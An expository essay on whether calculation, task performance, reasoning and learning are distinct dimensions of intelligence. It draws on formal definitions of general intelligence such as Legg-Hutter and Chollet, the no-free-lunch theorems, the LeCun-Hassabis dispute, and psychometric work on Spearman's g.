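# Calculation, task performance, general reasoning and self-improvement as separate dimensions of intelligence

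## Calculating, performing a task, reasoning and improving

People commonly use the word "intelligence" for four abilities: calculating, performing a task, reasoning about something new and improving with experience. Someone who is good at one is often good at the others, which may be why ordinary speech seldom separates them. In machines, the abilities can occur separately, at least in the simplest cases. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person but cannot reason about anything new or improve with experience. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have therefore asked how the four relate, and whether "general intelligence" is one thing or several.

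A 2026 Indian Express article on the uneven abilities of AI systems notes that pocket calculators could add, subtract and multiply much faster than a person but still could not replace an accountant. The accountant decides which figures to include and which rule applies to them, and has to explain the total to a client. But an accountant's job combines so many abilities that the comparison doesn't show which of them the calculator lacks, so a single bill is an easier example to analyze.

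### One bill

Calculation in the strict sense means carrying out a fixed procedure on given numbers. For example, to find the price of 47 chairs at £36 each, the method taught in school adds 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410 to get £1,692. A calculator carries out a similar fixed procedure on whatever numbers its user enters.

A clerk knows that the bill requires multiplication, but nothing in the calculator corresponds to this knowledge. If the clerk presses the plus key by mistake, the calculator correctly displays the sum, 83.

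Someone who reasons about the numbers may see that 36 is 4 less than 40, so 47 × 36 can be worked out more easily as 47 × 40 − 47 × 4, or 1,880 − 188. They can also see that the bill must be less than 50 × 40 = 2,000, so a display of 16,920 must be wrong. Someone who learns from this bill will do the next one better.

Several things can be measured here. Speed is the time it takes to reach 1,692, and accuracy is the share of bills that are correct. The calculator is far better on both. Choice of method includes the clerk's decision to multiply and the short cut through 40. Transfer is how much practice on this bill helps with a new problem, such as 53 × 28 or a bill with a discount. Lasting improvement is a gain that is still there next week. A clerk who only memorises "47 chairs, £1,692" has improved on that bill but learned nothing that helps with others.

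Speed, method, transfer and improvement differ in meaning, but they may still be correlated, just as tall people tend to be heavier even though height and weight are different things. Evidence is needed to show whether the four vary independently in actual people and machines, and experiments on arithmetic already provide some.

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, had people practise invented arithmetic problems many times over. At first they worked through the steps. By about the 60th exposure to a problem they had stopped doing so and simply remembered the answer. Psychologists had long described the effect of practice with a "power law", in which the time T for the Nth attempt is

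T = B × N^(−α)

where B is the time for the first attempt and α sets how quickly the time falls. Rickard found that the law held for working out the answer and held for remembering it, but failed for the two mixed together. People were getting faster at a method and also switching to a quicker one, and a single curve of falling times hides the switch. The learning was also highly specific to the practised problems. So a large gain in speed can come with very little transfer, although tasks designed for endless repetition are probably where one would most expect that result.

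In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested whether students notice absurd answers by programming an on-screen calculator to get some problems wrong. In their first study, it added 15 per cent to the right answer, so students working out the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942 saw 60 instead of 52. Of the 94 who used the calculator on this problem, 20 overrode the answer or re-entered the calculation. Eight of 109 did so when dividing 6,766 by 12. When the researchers raised the error to 120 per cent, so that the grandmother's age came out as 114, the figures rose to 53 of 87 on the subtraction and 16 of 110 on the division.

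The students could operate a calculator, and 97.5 per cent got the grandmother's age right when using one that worked correctly. But many did not check the output against what they knew. Students with higher scores on a test of numeracy (understanding of numerical concepts) were more likely to catch the errors, though no less likely to use the calculator. The others might have missed the errors because they weren't trying. In a third study, students offered a prize draw for good performance scored better on the mathematics problems but were no more suspicious of the calculator. The prizes were five-dollar gift cards, so this only partly rules out a lack of effort.

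### Terms for tasks, abilities and machines

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses "task" to mean a specified problem that maps inputs to outputs or actions. "47 × 36" and "work out what this customer owes" can have the same answer, but they are different tasks because the input to the second is a written order for chairs.

A skill is how well a person or system performs one particular task. An ability is a capacity that helps with many tasks, such as working memory, which holds the 1,880 in mind while one works out the 188. Researchers cannot observe an ability directly, so they infer it from performances. *Just aware enough* (2026) draws on an older distinction between competence, the knowledge that a system has, and performance, its use of that knowledge on one occasion. Researchers can infer too little from a performance, since a tired clerk who writes 1,682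 may understand multiplication thoroughly, or too much, since a clerk who has memorised 1,692 may not understand it at all.

A narrow system performs well only on one task or a group of closely related tasks. Generality is the breadth of tasks that a person or system can do or learn to do, and it comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a five-level scale. A system at the lowest level has mastered one specialty, such as a single game, and cannot apply its capabilities even to closely related specialties. At the highest level, a system can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

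The most important AI systems for this subject are language models. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units, that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units, to reduce the model's errors over a very large number of examples. Nobody writes the multiplication procedure into the weights by hand, so any ability a language model has to calculate 47 × 36 comes from training.

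A system's generality is the breadth of what it can do after training, not the breadth of its training objective. A language model that translates, writes programs and answers questions about chemistry is therefore much more general than a chess program. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) mentions that some people have called language models narrow because their makers train them only to predict words. That view confuses the training objective with the abilities that result from it.

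Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called step-by-step reasoning or a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. For the chairs, a model might write that 47 × 40 is 1,880, then subtract 188. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call AI that works this way "reasoning systems". The name describes a form of output, and separate tests are needed to find out whether such a system reasons in the sense of solving problems that its training did not already answer.

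A harness, also called scaffolding, is the software around a model that passes it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an external calculator that improves a system's performance in mathematics. With such a harness, a correct answer of 1,692 no longer shows that the model can multiply, because the model only had to recognise that the bill called for multiplication and the calculator did the rest.

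A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the usual kind of score as a weighted average:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) × E[R(π, μ)]

Here π is the system, M the set of tasks, μ one task in it, E[R(π, μ)] the system's expected result on that task, and p(μ) the task's weight in the total. Somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose a test consists of 90 multiplications and 10 bills described in plain words, all weighted equally. A calculator, with a helper who types in numbers but makes no decisions, scores 90 per cent. The same calculator scores 10 per cent if the test has 10 multiplications and 90 bills.

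Hernández-Orallo says that such scores measure performance, not intelligence. He recommends testing specialised systems on their tasks, and general systems on the abilities that would let them handle new problems. Tests of general abilities are harder to build, and their results are harder to use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) calls the link between measured general capabilities and performance on specific real-world tasks "often quite tenuous".

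A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is positive if people who multiply faster also tend to be better at spotting absurd answers, and near zero if knowing one score doesn't help predict the other. A positive correlation doesn't mean that two abilities are the same, and it doesn't show why they go together. The cause could be shared schooling or a shared mental resource.

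### When "computer" was a job

Until the mid-twentieth century, the word "computer" referred mainly to people. Lorraine Daston's *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2018) describes one of them, Edwin Dunkin, who began work at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in August 1838, aged seventeen. He sat on a high chair from eight in the morning to eight at night, filling in a large book of printed forms that broke the calculation of Mercury's position into small steps.

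An earlier French project had split the work much further. In 1791 the engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to produce some two hundred thousand logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the general formulas. Seven or eight people trained in algebra turned the formulas into additions and subtractions, and seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic carried these out, about a thousand a day. Prony had thus separated choosing a method from calculating. He reported that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with "the most limited intelligence". This was a manager's impression, not a controlled study, but it led the English mathematician Charles Babbage to conclude that if such workers could do the sums, a machine could.

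The Arithmometer of 1820, the first calculating machine reliable enough to sell, came into wide use only in the 1870s. According to Daston, people concluded from such machines that calculation, or at least some of it, was mindless, rather than that machines were intelligent.

Opinion about gifted calculators changed in the same way. Leonhard Euler and Carl Friedrich Gauss were both calculating prodigies and great mathematicians, and earlier admirers took their sums as early signs of genius. By about 1900, psychologists and mathematicians insisted that such cases were exceptions. The French psychologist Alfred Binet tested two prodigies in the 1890s and compared one of them with four cashiers from a Paris department store. The best cashier beat him at multiplying by small numbers, but he beat all four on problems with more digits. Binet attributed the prodigies' gift to memory and force of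 attention.

Calculation still takes thought, though, even when machines do the arithmetic. When the British Nautical Almanac office brought in calculating machines around 1930, its superintendent found that preparing the work for them took 20 or 30 per cent of the whole effort. A table of the Moon's positions that one man had formerly produced alone now required 100 to 120 sets of instructions for six or seven people. The machines also multiplied in their own ways. One treated numbers as sums of powers of ten, so that 47 × 36 became 12 hundreds, 45 tens and 42 units, which again makes 1,692. Whoever arranged the calculation had to understand all this, and now did the thinking that the person doing the sum had done before.

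Machines took over calculation long before any of them could hold a conversation, and people responded by no longer counting calculation as a mark of intelligence. Similar shifts have happened repeatedly since. Hernández-Orallo describes the "AI effect", in which a task stops counting as a problem for AI once a machine solves it without anything like full intelligence. Language models make that response harder to sustain, because one set of weights handles conversation, programming and mathematics, and it is no longer obvious that each success has a separate, unintelligent explanation.

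### Two claims

One claim is that intelligence has several dimensions, so people or systems can be equal in one and differ in another. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) build on this claim in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly AI that matches people across cognitive tasks. They divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and propose to report a profile of a system's strengths and weaknesses across them.

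The other claim is that one general capacity underlies the various abilities. In psychology, its main support is the general factor, a single statistical dimension that summarises the positive correlations among mental tests. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at the AI company OpenAI, relied on a similar idea when he contrasted machines with people in 2024. In a post quoted by The Indian Express, he wrote that knowledge and problem-solving abilities in the human brain "are all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. The AI researcher François Chollet told the same newspaper that AI has no general intelligence, only "a lot of different skills". He was assuming that a system can have any number of skills and still lack a general capacity. The competing formal definitions of intelligence are partly attempts to specify what else it would need.

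Both claims could be true. Clerks who multiply quickly may be more likely to catch the 16,920, perhaps because some common capacity helps with both, yet plenty of them could still send out the absurd bill. The claims are incompatible only in their extreme forms, which are that the general capacity accounts for everything and that the abilities are unrelated. The answer may also differ between people and machines. Abilities that develop together in a child, through the same brain and the same schooling, need not occur together in a device that an engineer built for one of them.

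## Definitions of general intelligence and the arguments over them

Researchers' definitions of general intelligence differ over whether it lies in what a system can do or in how it learns to do it, and over which tasks count. For example, nearly everyone would rank a person above a calculator or a chess program, but the reason depends on the definition.

### Success across all computable environments

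Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from definitions that experts had already given and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions in response. An environment is whatever supplies the observations and rewards, such as a board game or a bet on two coin tosses. Their formula gives an agent π a single number, its universal intelligence Υ(π):

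Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop, but a trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves.

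The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment in the total. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits, about one in a million.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Intelligence test makers count 10 as the right answer, so a preference for simplicity is already part of what people mean by intelligence.

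Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does very well in one environment and badly in nearly all the others. Chess also takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight in the total, and Deep Blue's score is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below an agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, takes the best-looking action nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. That agent would be very bad at chess but would learn something in almost every environment. A calculator would do no better than Deep Blue, since it would collect rewards only in environments that happened to reward correct sums.

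A person does much better than either machine in simple environments, and Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed. Legg and Hutter are less sure about complicated environments, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher than people.

The measure depends only on behaviour. A gigantic table with a good response stored for every situation would score as well as a system that worked the responses out. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care about how well a system works. That is reasonable for someone who wants to build useful machines, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how reasoning differs from retrieving an answer, because both get the same score whenever they produce the same answers.

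A more common objection is that Υ can't be computed for a person, a calculator or anything else, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that they offered a definition, not a test, and that a test could approximate it by generating random programs to serve as environments and weighting each result by the program's length. Legg and Veness set out to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

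Even with approximation, the length of a program still depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching to another machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but because the weight is 2^(−K), even a small change in K can change the weight greatly. Suppose that chess takes 1,000 bits to describe on an ordinary reference machine. Its weight is then 2^(−1000), which is almost zero. On a machine with chess built in as a three-bit instruction, the weight would be 1/8, and Deep Blue might outrank far more flexible agents. Legg and Hutter concede that rankings can change in this way. They expect the effect to be small for highly capable agents if the reference machine is simple, but they know of no elegant solution.

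*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them. I think this objection is more fundamental than the problem of computation. Preferring the simplest explanation may be a good way to decide what to believe, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should count for more. Somebody still has to choose the weights, just as somebody testing a calculator had to choose between 90 multiplications and 10.

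### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that playing chess well is good evidence of broader abilities in a person, but not in a machine. In the 1970s the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell pointed out that people use planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning to play chess. Many researchers assumed that a champion program would need the same abilities, but Deep Blue needed none of them.

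According to Chollet, developers can give a program skill without intelligence by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is how far what the test requires differs from what was enough in training. For instance, a learner sees in training that the point −0.75 on a line is labelled "false" and the point 0.15 is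 labelled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both points but fails if −0.1 turns out to be "true". Giving each new point the label of its nearest known neighbour would have produced the right answer.

In simplified notation, the formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as success and ω is the subjective value of reaching it. C is a course of training that leads to success, and p(C) is its probability. GD is the generalisation difficulty, between 0 and 1, while P stands for priors and E for experience. Chollet measures P and E as shares of the information needed for a solution, although E can exceed 1 if a learner has to see the same information repeatedly.

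Suppose that two learners reach equal skill, one after 10 examples and the other after 10 million. Both start with a fifth of the information they need, so P = 0.2. Suppose also that GD = 0.5, that ω and θ are both 1, and that training always succeeds. The quick learner gets the missing four-fifths from its 10 examples, so E = 0.8 and its score is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The slow learner absorbs very little from each example. If each one contains, on average, 4 per cent of the needed information that it has not yet absorbed, then E = 400,000 and its score is about 0.00000125.

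But the number of examples doesn't determine the score by itself. If nearly all of the 10 million examples were noise, or repeated things the second learner had already learned, its E could also be 0.8 and the two learners would have the same score. If a learner needs only ten examples because its developers built in most of the answer, it has a larger P and a smaller GD, and both lower its score.

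A calculator's engineers built in the whole multiplication procedure, so its generalization difficulty (GD) is practically zero, and so is its score on Chollet's measure of intelligence, however fast it multiplies. Deep Blue scores close to zero for the same reason. Chollet attributes the intelligence in both cases to the engineers, who could have applied the same thinking to other problems. People score well because they learn many unfamiliar tasks from little practice. Chollet built the ARC-AGI puzzle tests to measure this kind of learning.

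Chollet's formula shares some weaknesses with Legg and Hutter's. It relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so it too has to be approximated, and somebody has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet openly accepts this choice and recommends tasks that matter to people. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, raises a different doubt. Efficient learning is surely a sign of intelligence, but the everyday notion may cover more. Chollet would probably not mind, since he presents his definition as useful, not as the only true one.

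### Performance and generality as two axes

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a more practical approach with their "Levels of AGI" framework, which classifies systems by performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions: performance is "the depth of an AI system's capabilities" compared with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance.

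The levels run from 0, for no AI, to 5. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that a general system at Level 2, "Competent", must match the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. Level 3 requires the 90th percentile, Level 4 the 99th, and Level 5 requires outperforming every person. Narrow systems have their own levels. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top players of the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". The general systems of around 2024 reached only Level 1, "Emerging AGI".

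A calculator belongs at Level 0 because it isn't AI, even though it can multiply better than any person. A chess program that no person can beat is superhuman and narrow. People fit the scheme awkwardly, because hardly anyone can translate, program and do accounting as well as the median professional in each field. People are general mainly in what they can learn. The framework partly allows for this. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes the framework's general category as a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills.

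Using two axes prevents the common mistake of treating a very high score on one task as progress towards breadth. But *Defining AI Agents* reports a criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the generality axis has only two positions, narrow and general, so a program that plays fifty board games and one that plays only chess are both narrow. They proposed a five-level scale of mastered tasks instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the framework for treating autonomy separately from intelligence, but finds that the framework only partly specifies how to convert percentiles into levels and has no procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives a related definition, which compares AI with a well-educated adult across a range of cognitive abilities.

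### No free lunch

All of these definitions assume that some systems can be better than others over a broad range of problems. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, can seem to rule that out, because they state that no learner beats another when averaged over all possible problems.

A problem whose input is n bits and whose answer is a single bit has 2^n possible inputs. Each problem assigns an answer of 0 or 1 to every input, so there are 2^(2^n) different problems. That makes 16 problems for two bits, 256 for three and more than four billion for five.

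Suppose a learner with two-bit inputs has seen that 00, 01 and 10 all have the answer 0, and must now guess the answer for 11. Two of the 16 possible problems fit what it has seen, one in which the answer for 11 is 0 and one in which it is 1. If both are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time. The same holds for larger inputs, because for every problem in which an unseen input has the answer 1, another differs only in giving that input the answer 0.

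*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) works through a similar case with eight possible situations. Every learning algorithm predicts perfectly in one of them, gets everything wrong in another, has an error of one-third in three and an error of two-thirds in the remaining three. The average error is always one-half, so even a brilliant statistician would do no better on average than someone guessing by coin flip.

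The result depends on giving every problem equal weight, which *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) identifies as the crucial step. Equal weighting puts nearly all the weight on problems with almost no pattern. With 20-bit inputs, a full list of answers is 1,048,576 bits long, and there are fewer than 2^1,000,000 programs shorter than a million bits. Those programs can therefore produce less than one in 2^48,576 of the possible lists. Nearly all the others can be learned only by memorising the answers.

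In the world people live in, unsupported objects fall today as they did yesterday, and a learner that expects such regularities will do better than one that doesn't. Wolpert explains in mathematical terms in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that how well a learner generalises depends on how closely its assumptions match the real distribution of problems.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) argues that, under reasonable conditions, a single preference for simplicity is enough for good performance on all problems with some structure. Legg and Hutter reply that the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to their measure of intelligence, because they don't weight environments equally. So the theorem rules out a learner that needs no assumptions, but not one whose assumptions work almost everywhere that learning is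 possible.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public over whether people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his view that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, saying that people are bad at it compared with machines because they lack the memory to explore a large tree of possible moves.

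Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he wrote that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models, such as large language models, are approximately systems of this kind. He also thought it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and the Boeing 747.

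LeCun's conclusion needs two premises: that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible tasks, and that a system is general only if it can handle most of them. The first is very hard to deny because there are so many possible functions. Storing an arbitrary function of just 300 bits would take 2^300 bits of memory, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the same limit applies to every physical system, so if generality requires handling most possible tasks, nothing will ever be general, and the word can't be used to distinguish a person from a calculator. The argument therefore depends on LeCun's demanding definition of "general", and someone who uses the word for breadth that comes in degrees can accept his facts and reject his conclusion.

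The chess example doesn't support his argument much either, because it shows that people perform worse than machines at one game, which concerns performance rather than breadth. *On the Measure of Intelligence* has better evidence that human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a flat map, but when researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. People also handle shape puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Their abilities seem to depend on how closely a problem resembles finding their way around.

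Hassabis's theoretical argument also needs a premise about how brains learn, which his comparison with Turing machines doesn't provide. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any program. But carrying out a program that somebody else has supplied is calculation, whereas learning means finding a procedure that nobody has supplied. A laptop with unlimited memory could run any program, but it would learn nothing without software.

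Hassabis's remark about the 747 is stronger because it concerns what people have actually done. Humans did not evolve to design aircraft, so their ability to learn must extend well beyond the tasks that shaped it. Chollet makes the same observation but still calls people specialised. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can swim, climb and play basketball, even though human bodies did not evolve for these activities, but cannot survive on Venus. On that view, LeCun and Hassabis are both partly right, because people are general across a wide range of tasks that matter to them but highly specialised relative to all possible tasks.

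### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun and three other researchers developed his side of the dispute in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply to Hassabis that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, limits on memory, time and attention mean people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They propose to drop the term AGI and aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. A system with SAI could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they cannot do. Progress would be measured by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

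They require a definition to be achievable, consistent and measurable, and find that no existing definition meets all three requirements. They call Legg and Hutter's unachievable because no finite system could do well in so many environments. They call Chollet's inconsistent because he uses the word "general" for an intelligence that he admits is general only in a limited sense. Their table lists OpenAI's definition of AGI, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, twice, once under Morris and colleagues' name as inconsistent and once under OpenAI's as impossible to assess. These verdicts are rather strict, since Chollet said plainly what he meant by "general" and Legg and Hutter never required any system to reach a particular score.

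The case for specialisation rests partly on the no-free-lunch theorem and partly on limited resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among an endless list of tasks, each task gets almost nothing, so a specialist should perform better. Its proponents' main example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They doubt that the same AI should both predict protein shapes and fold laundry.

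The energy argument works only if the tasks have little in common. Much of the effort a person puts into learning algebra, for example, also helps with physics. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure and hurt when they compete. Experiments are needed to find out how often each happens, because the no-free-lunch theorem averages over problems that mostly have no structure to share.

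The proposal also fits its own example poorly. AlphaFold is an excellent specialist, but nothing in the paper suggests that it could learn to exceed people at translation or chess, so it falls far short of SAI, as do a calculator and a chess program. A person also falls short, because a person adapts widely but cannot exceed all human performance. A system that could become a specialist in anything people do would need a very broad capacity to learn, which is close to what many people mean by general intelligence. A defender of the proposal might answer that a collection of separate models could do this together, but something in the collection would still have to learn each new task or build a new specialist for it.

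Measuring speed of learning is sensible, but the measure has to account for priors, as Chollet's does. Otherwise, a system with the answer already built in would appear to learn instantly. Goldfeder and colleagues also do not specify what makes a task useful, so the choice of tasks and weights remains unsettled, as it does in the older definitions.

### The claim that current models are already general

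Other researchers argue that AI already has general intelligence. In a 2026 Nature article, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks wrote that "the evidence is clear" that AI has human-level intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the article as a claim that AGI has arrived, and dispute its view that language alone can be enough for intelligence. Their counterexample is Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "Coffee Test", in which a machine must make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen.

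The coffee test would be decisive only if general intelligence had to include physical action. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks from their general category, and a person who cannot move is still intelligent. Someone who accepts a purely cognitive definition can therefore ignore the test and ask how many cognitive tasks current models perform, and how well. Under the Levels of AGI framework, the systems of 2024 were already general to a small degree, so the claim that AI is general is much easier to support than the claim that it is general at a human level.

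Hassabis counted foundation models, along with brains, as approximate Turing machines. If that were enough for general intelligence, current models would already have it. Yet at Google's developer conference in 2026 he said AGI might arrive within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He has elsewhere defined AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". That definition requires actual performance, which is much harder to achieve than being able to learn anything in theory.

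The same article quotes LeCun, who says that intelligence means solving new problems without prior training and therefore denies that current language models are intelligent. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, takes a position between the two. He said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. A supporter of Legg and Hutter's definition could treat that failure to learn as one weakness to weigh against many strengths, whereas Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns.

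## Human test scores and abilities that come apart

Psychologists have long asked whether people have one general ability or many, and the evidence seems to conflict. In large groups, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But some people calculate brilliantly despite a low IQ, and others lose one ability after a brain injury but keep another.

### Spearman's correlations

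In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects had little in common. One of his tables gives the correlations between classics, French, English, mathematics, music and pitch discrimination, the ability to tell musical pitches apart. The highest correlation is 0.83, between classics and French, and the lowest is 0.40, between pitch discrimination and music.

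Psychologists call such uniformly positive correlations the positive manifold. This pattern was not inevitable, because scores in French and mathematics might well have been negatively correlated if time spent on one subject had left children less time for the other.

Spearman proposed that every test score depends on a general ability, which he called g, and on a specific ability that matters only for that test. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If g is all that two tests have in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. French has a loading of 0.882 and music has one of 0.646, so they should correlate at 0.57, and they do. The predicted correlation of 0.54 between English and pitch discrimination also matches the actual one. For mathematics and pitch discrimination, the prediction is 0.50, a little above the actual 0.45.

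A single factor fits larger collections of tests less well. A sample of Scottish people took the eleven parts of the WAIS-R, a standard intelligence test for adults. All 55 correlations between the parts were positive, from 0.14 to 0.72. But two parts, copying patterns with blocks and assembling cut-up pictures, have loadings of 0.70 and 0.56 on g. If g were all they shared, their correlation would be 0.39. It was 0.58, so they must share something else, presumably an ability to handle shapes. Arithmetic and repeating strings of digits also correlated more than g alone would explain, at 0.47 instead of 0.38. The psychologist Cyril Burt found similar extra correlations early on, and Spearman reluctantly accepted that there are "group factors", which affect some tests but not all.

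### How much one factor accounts for

To extract a first factor, a statistician finds the weighted total of the test scores that best captures the differences among people. One method starts with the unweighted total. The statistician calculates how strongly each test correlates with that total, uses the correlations as new weights, computes a new total and repeats until the weights stop changing. The final total is the first principal component. Tests that correlate strongly with all the others get the largest weights.

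In most collections of mental tests, the first factor carries 40 to 50 per cent of the variance, which is a measure of how much people's scores differ. A simple case shows where that figure comes from. Suppose that K tests all correlate with one another at r, and that each has a variance of 1, so the total variance is K. Since the tests are interchangeable, the component gives them equal weights. The plain sum of the scores has a variance of 1 for each test, plus r for each test paired with each other test:

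variance of the sum = K + K(K − 1)r

The squared weights of a principal component must add up to 1, so each weight here is 1/√K. That divides the variance by K and leaves 1 + (K − 1)r. As a share of the total variance, the component therefore takes

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 3.6)/10, or 46 per cent, of the variance, and each of the other nine accounts for 6 per cent. The Scottish results are similar. Their correlations average 0.42, for which the formula gives 47 per cent, and the actual squared loadings average 48 per cent.

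Saying that g explains nearly half the variance is therefore mostly another way of saying that mental tests correlate at about 0.4. It isn't separate evidence for a single ability. Even ten uncorrelated tests would have a first component that explained 10 per cent of the variance. The formula applies to any set of test-takers, and researchers have also extracted a general factor from the scores of AI models.

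In the Scottish sample, arithmetic has a loading of 0.68 on g, so g accounts for 0.68², or 46 per cent, of the variance in arithmetic scores. That figure describes differences among people, not how much of what a clerk does to multiply 47 by 36 is general thinking. The other 54 per cent of the variance is unrelated to g, so there must be many good reasoners who are poor at arithmetic.

### Where arithmetic belongs

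In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to replace g with seven primary abilities, one of them numerical. But these also correlated with one another. Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, split general ability in two. Fluid ability (Gf) is the capacity to solve new problems that can't be solved from learned knowledge and habits alone. Crystallised ability (Gc) is acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, and skill in using it.

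The most widely used model today, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, grew out of the work of Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. *More Than “Just 1 g”?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual form as a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities such as Gf and Gc in the middle, and individual tests or narrow abilities at the base. Although the theory bears his name, Horn opposed putting a general factor at the top.

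CHC theory divides mathematics among several broad abilities. Speed at simple sums comes under general processing speed (Gs), while knowing what a percentage is, or how long multiplication works, comes under quantitative knowledge (Gq). The clerk's shortcut of working out 47 × 36 from 47 × 40 takes fluid reasoning and short-term memory (Gsm). Calculating one bill for 47 chairs can therefore involve four broad abilities, and a fast clerk isn't necessarily strong in all of them.

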